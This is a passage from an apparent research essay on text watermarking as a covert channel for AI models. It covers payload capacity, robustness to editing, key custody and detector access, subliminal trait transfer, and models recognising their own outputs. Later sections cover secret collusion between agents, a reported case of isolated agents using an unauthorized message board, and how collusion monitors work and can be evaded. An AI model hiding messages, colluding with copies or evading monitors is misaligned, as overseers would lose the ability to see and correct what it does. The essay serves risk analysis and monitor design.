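The message doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If "overcast" has a 50% chance whether the message is 0 or 1, a receiver who sees it learns nothing about the message, even with the key, so the mutual information is zero. The same holds for every later token, so a longer text doesn't help. Kim and colleagues also prove that the capacity shrinks towards zero as the permitted deviation does.

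A watermark can carry a message even when each word's probability, averaged over keys, is the same for every message. Under one key, "overcast" might have a 75% chance of appearing if the message is 0 and a 25% chance if it is 1, while another key reverses these chances. The average is 50% for either message, but a receiver who knows the key can treat the word as evidence for one message over the other.

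A provider that keeps one key for months doesn't benefit from that average. Kim and colleagues held the key fixed, sampled the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts, and compared marked with unmarked output. For ArcMark, the best possible test had an advantage of 46% to 57%, so it could correctly classify a single token as marked or unmarked about 73% to 79% of the time. For BiMark, an earlier multi-bit scheme, the advantage was 51% to 65%. These figures include a little sampling noise. An outsider would need thousands of repeated queries to learn what to look for in each context.

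SimpleMark instead caps the deviation for each key and message at a chosen level, such as 5% per token. A lower cap makes the watermark harder to notice, but more text is needed to read the payload, so the tests used texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens for the tightest settings.

The theorem is compatible with the perfectly secure steganography of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, which hides messages without changing the distribution of the text, because their guarantee holds only on average over encrypted messages that look random. For one particular encrypted message, the text is far from its usual distribution.

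This favors a covert sender over an honest provider. If a sender freshly encrypts each message, the tilts average out, while a provider that puts the same account number in every response tilts them all the same way. Jiang and colleagues suggest that providers include the fastest-changing digits of a time stamp in the payload. An attacker would then have to collect about 100,000 responses to one prompt in a second or less.

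### What recent schemes recover

Many papers report bit accuracy, the share of bits the receiver gets right. This measure makes payloads look larger than they are, because random guessing already scores 50% and a single wrong bit can change an account number to someone else's.

With StealthInk, Jiang and colleagues put 24 bits into 200 tokens from Llama-2-7B and recovered 87.5% of the bits. If the errors were independent, only about 4% of messages would arrive intact. The standard formula for a channel with random errors gives the amount that a perfect error-correcting code could rescue:

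24 × (1 − H(0.125)) ≈ 11 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Larger payloads barely help. At 36 bits the accuracy was 83.3%, which corresponds to about 12.5 useful bits, and at 48 bits it was 78.7%, or about 12. Meanwhile the watermark got worse at its open purpose. With 1% false alarms, the detector caught 85% of marked texts at 24 bits, 75% at 36 and 62% at 48. Simmons's trade-off between hidden bits and authentication shows up here in measurements.

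*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovers many more whole messages from text of the same length by adding error correction. It encodes a 32-bit message as 64 bits, using the extra bits to correct errors, and spreads each bit over many tokens. The decoder gives more weight to bits with a clear majority of votes than to bits that were nearly tied. Doubling the number of bits lowered the accuracy of each one from 96.7% to 90.5%, but the share of messages recovered whole rose from 55.9% to 89.8%, compared with 20.8% for BiMark.

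ArcMark also uses error correction. The key arranges the vocabulary in a circle, and the message determines a target point on the circle for each token. The sampler favors tokens near that point. The receiver then looks for the message whose targets best fit the whole text.

| Scheme | Payload and length | Recovered from unedited text | Recovered after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthInk, Jiang and colleagues | 24 bits in 200 tokens | 87.5% of bits | Not reported at this length |
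| StealthInk | 24 bits in 300 tokens | 92.0% of bits | 83.2% with 30% other text mixed in; 57% to 61% after paraphrasing |
| *MirrorMark*, tournament version | 36 bits in 300 tokens | 97.3% of bits | Not reported at this length |
| MirrorMark, tournament version | 36 bits in 400 tokens | 96.8% of bits | 83.2% with 40% other text mixed in; 52.2% after paraphrasing |
| ArcMark, Gilani and colleagues | 16 bits in 200 tokens | 97.0% of whole messages | 79.8% after translating about 30% of sentences into French and back |
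| WeaveMark, Park and colleagues | 16 bits in 200 tokens | 96.6% of whole messages | 86.0% after replacing 10% of words with synonyms |
| WeaveMark | 32 bits in 200 tokens | 89.8% of whole messages | Not reported for this payload |

Several of these tests use 200 tokens, which is also the length at which the European duty to mark text begins. A text just long enough to need a mark could therefore carry 16 bits very reliably and 32 bits most of the time. Recovery drops quickly in shorter texts, with ArcMark recovering 90.3% of 16-bit messages at 100 tokens and 59.8% at 50.

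These results probably make the method look better than it is. Most of the tests had small open models continue news articles at a setting that keeps the choice of words fairly random. On Qwen3-8B, ArcMark's 97.0% dropped to 91.6%. Under He and colleagues' limit, the lowest possible rate of missed watermarks rises as a model's output becomes more predictable, so a large commercial model answering a factual question or writing code would have less room for hidden bits.

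### What editing destroys

Light edits make a payload gradually harder to recover. If someone mixes in other text or swaps a few words, the remaining tokens still provide evidence for the right bits, and error correction can fix some of the errors. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) tests 24 bits in 200 tokens against random replacements, insertions and deletions, and finds that recovery declines steadily as the edits increase.

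If the sampler assigns bits to tokens by counting, inserting or deleting one word shifts every later position, so a small edit can do disproportionate harm. MirrorMark avoids this by using nearby words to determine where each count restarts, which limits the damage to a short stretch of text.

After a language model paraphrased the text, however, the receiver got only 52.2% of MirrorMark's bits right, when guessing would get about 50%. StealthInk's accuracy after paraphrasing was 57% to 61%, which amounts to less than one useful bit out of 24.

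The watermark's presence survives rewriting better than its payload does. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 22% of the paraphrased MirrorMark texts, close to the 26% for a zero-bit tournament watermark. Detection only requires the remaining evidence to add up to an unusual total, but to recover the payload, the correct value has to score highest at every payload position, and a paraphrase leaves too little evidence for each one.

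### Codes that look random

Error correction adds redundancy, a pattern that a warden might use to detect the hidden message. In 2024 the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes to solve this problem. The encoded message looks like random bits to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can decode it even after a fraction of the bits have changed. A sampler can use these bits in place of its usual random numbers. Gilani and colleagues describe the resulting watermarks as robust to edits and hidden from efficient adversaries without the key.

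The zero-capacity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the output distribution under each key exactly matches the unwatermarked model's. A pseudorandom code changes that distribution, but the change is infeasible to detect with realistic computing power. Hopper and colleagues proved the same kind of security for steganography.

The idea works especially well for images, which have far more entropy than a short text. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song built a watermark that chooses the starting noise with a pseudorandom code, and a receiver with the key runs the process backwards to estimate that noise. The watermark can robustly encode 512 bits in an image, or up to 2,500 if nobody tries to remove it. Even 512 bits is 16 times the 32 bits that WeaveMark puts into 200 tokens.

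### The square-root law

Whether a sender can keep hiding bits without being caught depends on how well they can imitate innocent text. If each hidden bit leaves a slight statistical trace, the traces add up, and the sender has to hide fewer bits per token as the total text grows. Steganography researchers call this the square-root law, because the number of bits a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the text's length.

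Suppose a scheme shifts an even choice between two words by δ, so that one word has a probability of 0.5 + δ. By Cachin's measure, each such choice gives the warden about 2.9 × δ² bits of evidence, and n choices give 2.9 × n × δ². To keep that total constant, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The amount of hidden information is roughly proportional to n × δ, so it grows in proportion to √n. A sender who can safely hide 10 bits in 1,000 tokens can therefore hide about 100 bits in 100,000 tokens, rather than the 1,000 bits that growth in proportion to length would allow.

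The law doesn't apply to a sender who knows the exact distribution of innocent text and can reproduce it, because the sender's messages then leave no statistical trace that could accumulate. A sampler can do this because it receives the model's exact probabilities at every step.

Guo and colleagues prove that under these conditions the payload can grow in direct proportion to the text's length while the difference from normal text shrinks towards zero. Their scheme needs a large supply of shared secret bits. In the two-token case, it uses half a bit of key per token to send half a bit of message. The receiver also has to know the general statistics of the text, though not the prompt. In a small test on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, they sent 0.375 bits per token with fewer than 10% of bits wrong, in text with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token. The test covered only two blocks of eight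 tokens, and the computation grows so fast with length that longer texts are currently infeasible.

For a model that controls only its own probabilities, the square-root law is the better guide to how long it could keep sending hidden messages, at least if the warden has a good idea of what an honest model would have been likely to say.

### More bits, or bits that last

On this evidence, watermarks add durability rather than capacity. WeaveMark carries 32 bits in 200 tokens, about the same density as Zamir's demonstration of ordinary steganography, which also required only the text and a key to read the message. Methods in which the receiver knows the model and the prompt can come much closer to the 300-bit limit, so someone who only wanted to move as much data as possible would have no reason to use a watermark.

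However, Zamir's messages break easily, while ArcMark still delivered about four in five of its 16-bit messages after nearly a third of the sentences were machine-translated into another language and back. Surviving such changes matters for text that people copy, trim and repost.

The advantage holds only under light editing, whereas a message hidden in the choice of facts can survive a paraphrase. It also comes from the error-correcting code, which anyone who controls the sampler could use without a watermark. But if a provider had already deployed a multi-bit watermark, the code would be tested and running on every response, and an insider would only have to change the payload.

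### What 24 bits could convey

Twenty-four bits can distinguish 16,777,216 possibilities. In ordinary spelling that is only five letters, but a sender and receiver who have agreed on a list in advance can use it much more efficiently. It is enough to pick out:

- one account among almost 17 million
- one minute in a period of 32 years
- one patch of the Earth's surface about 5.5 kilometers across
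- two of the 1,000 missile silos in Simmons's example, at ten bits each

Two instances of a model could use a 24-bit message to choose one of millions of prearranged plans or to answer 24 yes-or-no questions. At StealthInk's measured error rate for 200 tokens, the message would carry about 11 useful bits, enough to distinguish about 2,000 possibilities.

A 128-bit encryption key would fit into six watermarked texts, while the weights of a one-terabyte model would need more than 300 billion. A text watermark could therefore plausibly carry a signal, a name or a password, but not a stolen model.

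## Who can write the mark and who can read it

Sending even a short message through a watermark requires a sender that can vary the mark and a receiver that can detect the difference. The language models in Claude and Gemini can do neither with their own watermarks, because the sampler applies the mark and no instance of the model has the key.

The other parties that handle the mark have more power, and one company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, holds the key and runs the detector for its own models. The table covers the case where the sampler applies the watermark.

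| Party | What it can write | What it can read | What it would need to send a message through the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (its weights) | Word probabilities, but not the watermark's pattern | The wording | The key, access to the marking software, or training that puts a pattern into its weights |
| Sampler | The watermark and every choice of word | The probabilities, the text and normally the key | Altered code, and a recipient who knows what to look for |
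| Outside watermark vendor | Whatever its code puts into the output | Nothing, unless it keeps a key or runs the detector | A hidden function in its code, and a recipient who sees the output |
| Key holder | Marked text of its own, using any open model | Whether the mark is present, and any payload | Somewhere to post text, and a recipient with the key or a detector |
| Detector operator | The detector's answers | The marks in texts that people submit | A recipient who submits texts |
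| User | Prompts, edits, and mixtures of marked and unmarked text | The wording, open metadata and any detector the user may query | A recipient with access to the detector |

### Vendors, keys and users

The sampler has the most control because it chooses every word. A vendor that supplies the marking code can have the same control without working for the provider. The European Commission's *Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) let providers rely on outside vendors only if the vendors had adhered to the Code and demonstrated that their products complied. The corresponding passage of the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* drops that condition and leaves the responsibility with the provider. Someone who subverted a popular vendor's software could write hidden values into the output of many companies at once.

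In a scheme like SynthID-Text, it is hard to let someone read the mark without also letting them write it, because the detector and the sampler use the same key. Someone who steals the key can run the tournament sampling on an open model and produce text that passes as Claude's. Asymmetric watermarks avoid this by using one secret to write the mark and different information to detect it. The March draft would have required providers with such watermarks to share what others need for detection.

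But Li and colleagues show that no decoder can recover more about a secret than the sampler put into the text. Someone with the key to a zero-bit watermark, for example, learns only that the mark is there.

If a provider gave every instance its own key, the same kind of mark would also identify the instance. For an ideal distortion-free scheme, Li and colleagues put the necessary text length at about log₂(N/δ)/h tokens, where N is the number of possible writers, δ/N is the chance of wrongly naming any particular innocent one, and h is the entropy per token. With 1,000 instances, δ = 1% and 1.5 bits per token, the length is about 11 tokens. Practical schemes need far more, and the calculation also assumes that the decoder knows the model's probabilities and that the text is unedited.

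Users can write the mark indirectly. Anthropic warns that when a person asks Claude to proofread or translate text they wrote, the result may carry Claude's watermark. For signed metadata, a user may also get the private key. The Code requires providers to keep signing keys confidential except where secure handling isn't possible, such as in software that runs on the user's own computer. A user who extracted the key from such software could sign any values they liked.

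### Marks trained into the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs it with their own sampler, so they can leave out the watermarking step. Putting the watermark in the weights is meant to prevent this, because the model then produces marked text even with an ordinary sampler.

The March draft allowed providers to embed watermarks during training, while the model generates content, or in the finished output. The final Code mentions only the last two, but it introduces them with "for instance", so it doesn't rule out embedding them during training. Providers may also use an alternative technique if they can prove it meets the law's four requirements.

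An earlier draft of the Code, from December 2025, would have imposed binding duties on signatories that supply models. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the final Code only encourages them to apply marks at the model level because Article 50 binds the providers of AI systems. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization, went further, proposing that companies releasing base models mark them during training, that developers who fine-tune those models preserve the mark where feasible, and that hosting platforms keep or add marks. Open-source systems are not exempt from the marking duty, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

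The Code uses "model watermarking" for a mark that the system adds during generation. Anthropic describes its text watermark as applied "at the model level", meaning in every Claude product. Neither phrase means that the mark is in the model's weights.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can put a text watermark into a model's weights. Suppose the original model gives "overcast" a 50% chance after four particular tokens, but the watermark key makes the sampler pick it 75% of the time. Distillation trains a second model to assign the 75% itself, along with every other change in probability it can learn. The second model then needs no separate watermarking step.

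Another way to watermark text is to change the model's weights directly. In *GaussMark* (2025), Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin add small random numbers to some of the weights and keep those numbers as the key. The detector calculates how slight changes to these weights would affect the probability of a text, then checks whether the result correlates with the key. It therefore needs the model and the key as well as the text.

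In both methods, the model rather than the sampler produces the mark, so every marked word passes a replay check. Whoever trains the model decides what the mark contains.

Learning to produce a watermark in training doesn't by itself let a model send messages through it. A mark fixed in training has the same content in every text, like a printer's serial number. To send new messages, the model would have to vary the pattern to encode each one. *TrojanStego* showed that training can produce a related ability, but a model doesn't need that ability to learn a zero-bit watermark through distillation.

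Published weights also make the mark easier to read. Anyone who has both the marked model and its unmarked original can compare the probabilities they assign to a text. In the one-layer example, half of all even choices have a 75–25 split and the other half remain even. By Cachin's measure, marked text then gives

½ × (1 − H(0.25)) ≈ 0.094 bits of evidence per choice

where H(0.25) is the entropy of a 75–25 choice. Over 200 such choices the total is about 19 bits, which is strong evidence that the marked model wrote the text. The two sets of weights together do the job of a key.

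Marks in a model's weights may not survive changes to the model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested existing methods against common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models, or storing the weights at lower precision, and concluded that none was durable enough. A covert sender who relied on such a mark would have the same problem.

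The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* also describes marks that can be added to the weights of large models without training. These marks identify a copy of the model and are separate from marks in the text it generates.

### Learning a watermark from marked text

Distillation can also happen without the provider's help, because people train models on text that other models wrote. Two studies from 2024 examined the effects of training on watermarked text.

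Gu, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tried to teach models three kinds of watermark, including a green-list scheme and Aaronson's. The student model learned either from the teacher model's full watermarked probabilities or only from samples of marked text. With both methods, the original detector recognized the students' text, even when the students used an ordinary sampler.

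Learning from samples matters more here because it requires neither the key nor access to the teacher's sampler. The student needed many more samples when the watermark distorted the text less, and further training on ordinary text weakened what the student had learned.

A watermark should also be much harder to learn if it depends on more preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a student has 100,000 patterns to learn if the scheme uses one preceding token. SynthID-Text uses four, which gives 10²⁰ possible combinations. Most of these never occur in any training set, so a student could learn the tilt only after common runs of words.

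Sander, Fernandez, Durmus and colleagues (2024) looked for much fainter traces in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They call a watermark radioactive if training on marked text leaves a detectable trace in the new model. With access to the new model's weights, they could detect marked training data with high confidence (a p-value below 10⁻⁵) even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

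Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this work to SynthID-Text in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* Their student models inherited watermarks, but the inherited watermark was weaker when the original used more preceding tokens. They also found that developers could remove the inherited watermark while keeping most of what the student had learned.

These experiments show that a model can learn to write a pattern without being given the key, but not that it can read one. A student model that picks "overcast" more often after certain words may be unable to report that someone else's text does the same, just as people can have an accent without being able to describe it.

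The student models also did not choose what to send. A zero-bit watermark that passes into a new model indicates only that the model trained on marked text. Such transfers could become common now that Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, since some of that text will end up in other companies' training data.

### Traits that pass through training data

Training data can carry much more than a watermark from one model to another. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026.

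In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything besides numbers in the expected format, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Both teacher and student started as GPT-4.1 nano. When asked for its favorite animal, the student said owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

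In a more worrying version, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students in the control groups. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about math problems.

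The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. It did work between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, apparently because both started from the same weights.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose the teacher and student start from identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own is

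Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, a sufficiently small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. The argument no longer applies when the two models start with different weights, because the same outputs can then correspond to quite different changes.

In the same study, the student did not pick up the trait when the researchers put the number lists in its prompt instead of training it on them. Running instances that exchange messages during a task therefore can't pass traits this way unless someone later trains a model on those messages.

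The channel also seems fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

The signal in these experiments came from the teacher's own probabilities, so it didn't require a watermark. The researchers gave the teacher a trait, and its outputs carried traces of that trait as a side effect, without the teacher composing a message. The experiments are evidence that related models can influence each other through innocent-looking data, but they don't show that marking laws make this easier.

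### Detectors as readers

A model without the key can still learn about a watermark if it can query a detector. Under the final Code, a provider may offer its detector as a public specification, downloadable software or an online service. Of these, only an online service reliably keeps a watermark's secret key from users.

Detection must generally be free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their costs are substantial, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. If the general public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector.

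Providers may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts because the results are less reliable. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods become standard. In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl argues that the Code should restrict access more widely, because a detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. He objects that detectors for photos, video and audio are open by default, even though malicious actors have the most to gain in those media.

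Anthropic relies on this exception for the private preview of its text detector, which is also open to selected companies that have to check marks on their own Claude output. It plans to widen access to the detection API, which lets other software query the detector. A company with access could connect the API to its own AI agents, and an instance of Claude could then check for the mark. Anyone can already use Anthropic's free checker for signed metadata in files.

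A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit per query, and errors reduce this further. Suppose a sender used marked text for a 1 and unmarked text for a 0, equally often. At the detection rates that Chen and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text on Llama-3.2-3B, the recipient would learn:

| Length of text | Bits conveyed by the detector's answer | Most bits the wording could hide, at 1.5 bits per token |
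|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | 0.54 | 225 |
| 250 tokens | 0.82 | 375 |

A person could send bits through the presence or absence of the watermark by writing some texts with the model and others by hand. The model can't switch the watermark off and could only weaken it by writing very predictably.

A detector conveys more information when its answers are more detailed. The Code lets providers report what proportion of a text is AI-generated and where the AI changes are. Suppose a detector checks ten passages of 250 tokens separately. A user who mixes marked and unmarked passages could send up to ten bits, or about eight at the same error rates. A zero-bit watermark would then carry a message, but only through the way the user arranged the passages. To prevent this, a provider can limit the public answer to yes, no or uncertain, which conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per query.

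Privacy rules make this kind of use harder to spot. Providers must delete submitted content immediately after checking it and may normally keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. They could notice an agent that sends thousands of queries, but they couldn't study the texts later.

Interoperability will change who can read the marks. Fact-checkers currently have to try each provider's detector in turn, as IPTC (2026) points out, and signatories have until February 2, 2027 to fix this. Freshfields lists four solutions. Two of them, routing queries to the right detector and adding a public signpost, leave each key with its provider. The third, a shared detector, is riskier because if the consortium that runs it holds several providers' keys, it can write their marks, and a single break-in could let an attacker forge them all. The effect of the fourth, any comparable solution,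 depends on its design.

All four would make it easier for software, including an AI agent, to find out which company's model wrote a text.

### Recognizing a copy without a payload

Even if the mark carries no message, an instance that grades answers might give an answer a better score if it can tell from the mark that a copy of itself wrote that answer. The monitor would then have no hidden message to find.

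Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found signs of such favoritism in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model which summaries were its own and how good each one was. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, which suggests that recognition causes at least some of the bias.

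Other researchers have found much weaker recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions that might help them pick out their own answers. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of which model had written it. Bai and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models in *Know Thyself?*, and only four ever named themselves as the author of a text. Accuracy was rarely better than chance, and the models mostly guessed that GPT or Claude had written each text.

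The results differ partly because the studies used different tasks. A model that prefers a familiar style when comparing two summaries may still be unable to name the author of a single text. Newer models may also do better at both.

A watermark doesn't help with any of this unless the model can use a detector. With a detector, an instance of Claude could replace an unreliable guess based on style with a fairly reliable test, at least for texts of a few hundred tokens. The test would identify the provider but not the particular instance, unless the provider used separate keys. It would also sometimes be wrong, since a person's essay may carry the mark after Claude has proofread it.

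An instance would often learn nothing new from a detector. Developers who assign several copies of a model to one job may say so in the instructions, and the copies can also identify themselves to each other. The mark would matter most where someone has hidden the author's identity, as in blind grading or when one model reviews another's work for safety problems. In those cases, an overseer can deny the reviewer access to the detector or use a reviewer from a different model family.

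## Whether models pass hidden messages and monitors can tell them from marks

A reviewer that favors its own copies may be biased without colluding with anyone. Motwani and colleagues define collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. They call it secret collusion when the agents use steganography to make their messages look innocuous. A reviewer that merely recognizes a copy's style or watermark has received no message, so it doesn't meet this definition.

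Training agents to maximize reward could teach them to collude secretly, even if nobody intended it and the agents have no wish to deceive. Suppose training rewards agents for doing a task well and penalizes them heavily if an overseer catches them colluding. If colluding improves the result, hidden collusion gets the most reward, honest work gets less, and open collusion gets the least.

### What colluding agents must share

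Motwani and colleagues list what both sides have to know for three kinds of steganography: schemes that alter an ordinary text, schemes that no monitor with realistic computing power can detect, and perfectly secure schemes.

| What both sides must know | Altered text | Secure against realistic computing power | Perfectly secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which symbols can carry the message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
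| How to encode and decode it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sampling temperature, which sets how random the token choices are | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public keys or a shared random number generator | No | Yes | No |
| A one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message | No | No | Yes |

A required watermark does not give a model anything on this list. The watermark's key could seed a shared random number generator, but only the sampler and the detector have the key.

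Copies of one model may settle on the same convention without discussing it, because their weights are identical. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 and a copy of itself picked the same random integer about half the time. They agreed on a simple coding scheme about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16%. In a group test, agents coordinated without the overseer noticing in about 26% of attempts. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of that time, which are now long outdated.

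### What newer models can do

In *Despite Instructions*, the most successful pair of agents passed on one of four secret values with 98.8% accuracy (guessing would give 25%), which is nearly 2 bits per message. The sender was told to keep the value confidential, and a monitor approved every final message. A receiver given the same messages without the history of earlier exchanges did no better than chance. Other models did worse as senders. One succeeded in three games out of ten, and the monitor rejected most of another's final messages.

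In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested model copies whose only contact was a single text. When the signal could be obvious, five of seven models succeeded more than 90% of the time. When it had to be inconspicuous, one model scored 92%, the next best 64%, and the rest below 40%. The inspector was a small model playing a casual reader, so a more suspicious monitor might have caught more.

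Agreeing on an undetectable scheme seems harder. In the samples reported in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents agreed on parts of such a scheme but never on all of it.

In the best-known real case, agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unauthorized message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their communication didn't depend on hidden text. METR (2026) reported that it involved roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

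These studies show that some current models can pass short messages through wording they control, which they could do with or without a marking law. None of the studies tested whether a deployed watermark helps agents communicate.

### How monitors look for collusion

The classical way to find a hidden message is to compare a text with ordinary ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because an overseer collecting clean examples would already have to know which ones hide something. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models that examples from one may not be a useful comparison for another.

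*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes looking for patterns across many runs instead. Suppose several agents bid in repeated auctions. If they act independently, the wording of one agent's messages shouldn't help predict which of the others wins. The monitor measures how strongly the wording and the wins are linked, then shuffles the agents' identities many times and measures again. If the real link is stronger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the agents may be coordinating. The detector combines this test with statistics on word choice, timing and the use of software tools.

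The paper's result tables contain placeholders, so it provides no measured error rates. It does provide a limit on what any such test can achieve:

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is Cachin's measure of the difference between innocent and message-carrying behavior, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the sender keeps ε to 0.005, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 6% of messages. A sender can usually lower ε by sending less, and a slow channel may be enough to cause harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that agents can use a channel of negligible capacity to select a damaging outcome if they reserve it for the few facts that matter most.

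A monitor also needs many clean episodes to set its threshold. Targeting a false alarm rate of 1% takes about 100, and 0.1% takes about 1,000. Even if 100 clean episodes produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be 3%. The clean episodes must also resemble the ones the monitor will see later. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that rewording the agents' prompts was enough to break the guarantee on false alarms.

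### Measured error rates

Providers can look inside their own models, which should make detection easier. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. A probe scores how suspicious each agent is, and a second test combines the group's scores.

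The second test is difficult because nobody knows which agents might be colluding. Eight agents can form 247 groups of two or more. One approach calculates, for each group, how many times more probable the scores would be if that group were colluding than if nobody were. It then takes either the highest of these ratios or their average. Rose and colleagues found that neither method, nor any simpler rule they tried, was best in every situation. They also describe a version that keeps a running score during a conversation, much like the replay monitor described earlier.

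In a card game with hidden signals, the best probing method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means the method rated every colluding group more suspicious than every honest one and 0.5 is chance. A Claude model that read only the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents had started colluding without instructions.

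Mohsin and Rahman show why such high scores can mislead. In the earlier tests, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published type of probe then scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than chance. The timing of the test also matters. A simple rule that looked only at the votes scored 0.99 after the agents had voted but found nothing before the vote.

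They then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and freely chosen whether to collude. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 45% of attempts before the vote, while the best monitor reading the agents' public positions caught 5%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the group's preferred option by then, so the text contained little evidence of collusion.

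*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) presents a detection method that needs no access to the model's internals. The method rewords a message without changing its meaning, then replays the recipient's decision. It repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that lacks the recipient's private instructions and notes. If only the recipient's decision changes, the wording probably carried something that only the recipient could use.

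In a simulated market, the difference between recipient and outsider, which can be at most 1, was 0.48 to 0.59 when the agents used a hidden code and −0.10 to −0.01 when they didn't. A monitor that read all the sellers' messages wrongly flagged nine of ten honest markets. When it read only the sender's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets, including those with a code. The experiment had only ten markets per condition, and the sender's messages were scripted. Comparing recipient and outsider also can't detect a code carried by what a message means, since rewording doesn't change the meaning.

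### What a flag means when messages are rare

A test can have good error rates and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that one output in 10,000 hides a message. (This is only an illustration, and the true rate could be far lower or higher.) A test flags 90% of outputs with a hidden pattern and 1% of clean ones. In a million outputs:

- 100 hide a message, and the test flags 90 of them.
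- 999,900 are clean, and the test flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, so a flag means a 0.9% chance of a message.

If every output carries a watermark and the test can't distinguish watermarks from hidden messages, it flags 90% of all outputs. That is 900,000 outputs, of which 90 hide a message. The chance that a flagged output hides a message falls to 0.01%, the same as for an output picked at random, so the flag no longer helps find hidden messages.

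The table applies the same calculation to the error rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured, with group discussions in place of single outputs.

| Test | Messages or attempts flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, no watermark | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Example, watermark looks like a message | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's probe | 45% | 1% | 0.45% |
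| Mohsin and Rahman's best text reader | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |

The first test would need a false alarm rate of about one in 11,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Setting a threshold for that rate would take more than 11,000 clean outputs.

Relying on repeated flags is more practical. If the same agent keeps sending messages and the test's errors are independent, a second flag raises the chance that the agent is hiding messages from 0.9% to about 45%, and a third raises it to about 99%. This works because a hidden message is 90 times as likely as clean text to cause a flag. In the watermarked case, a hidden message is no more likely to cause a flag than text without one, so even a hundred flags would not change the chance.

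### Telling marks from messages with the key

The key solves this problem because it tells the monitor what the provider's clean text should look like. Suppose 100 responses contain the same four tokens, after which the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, but the watermark raises "overcast" to 75%. A monitor without the key expects "overcast" about 50 times. If it appears 75 times, five standard deviations more than expected, the monitor raises an alarm.

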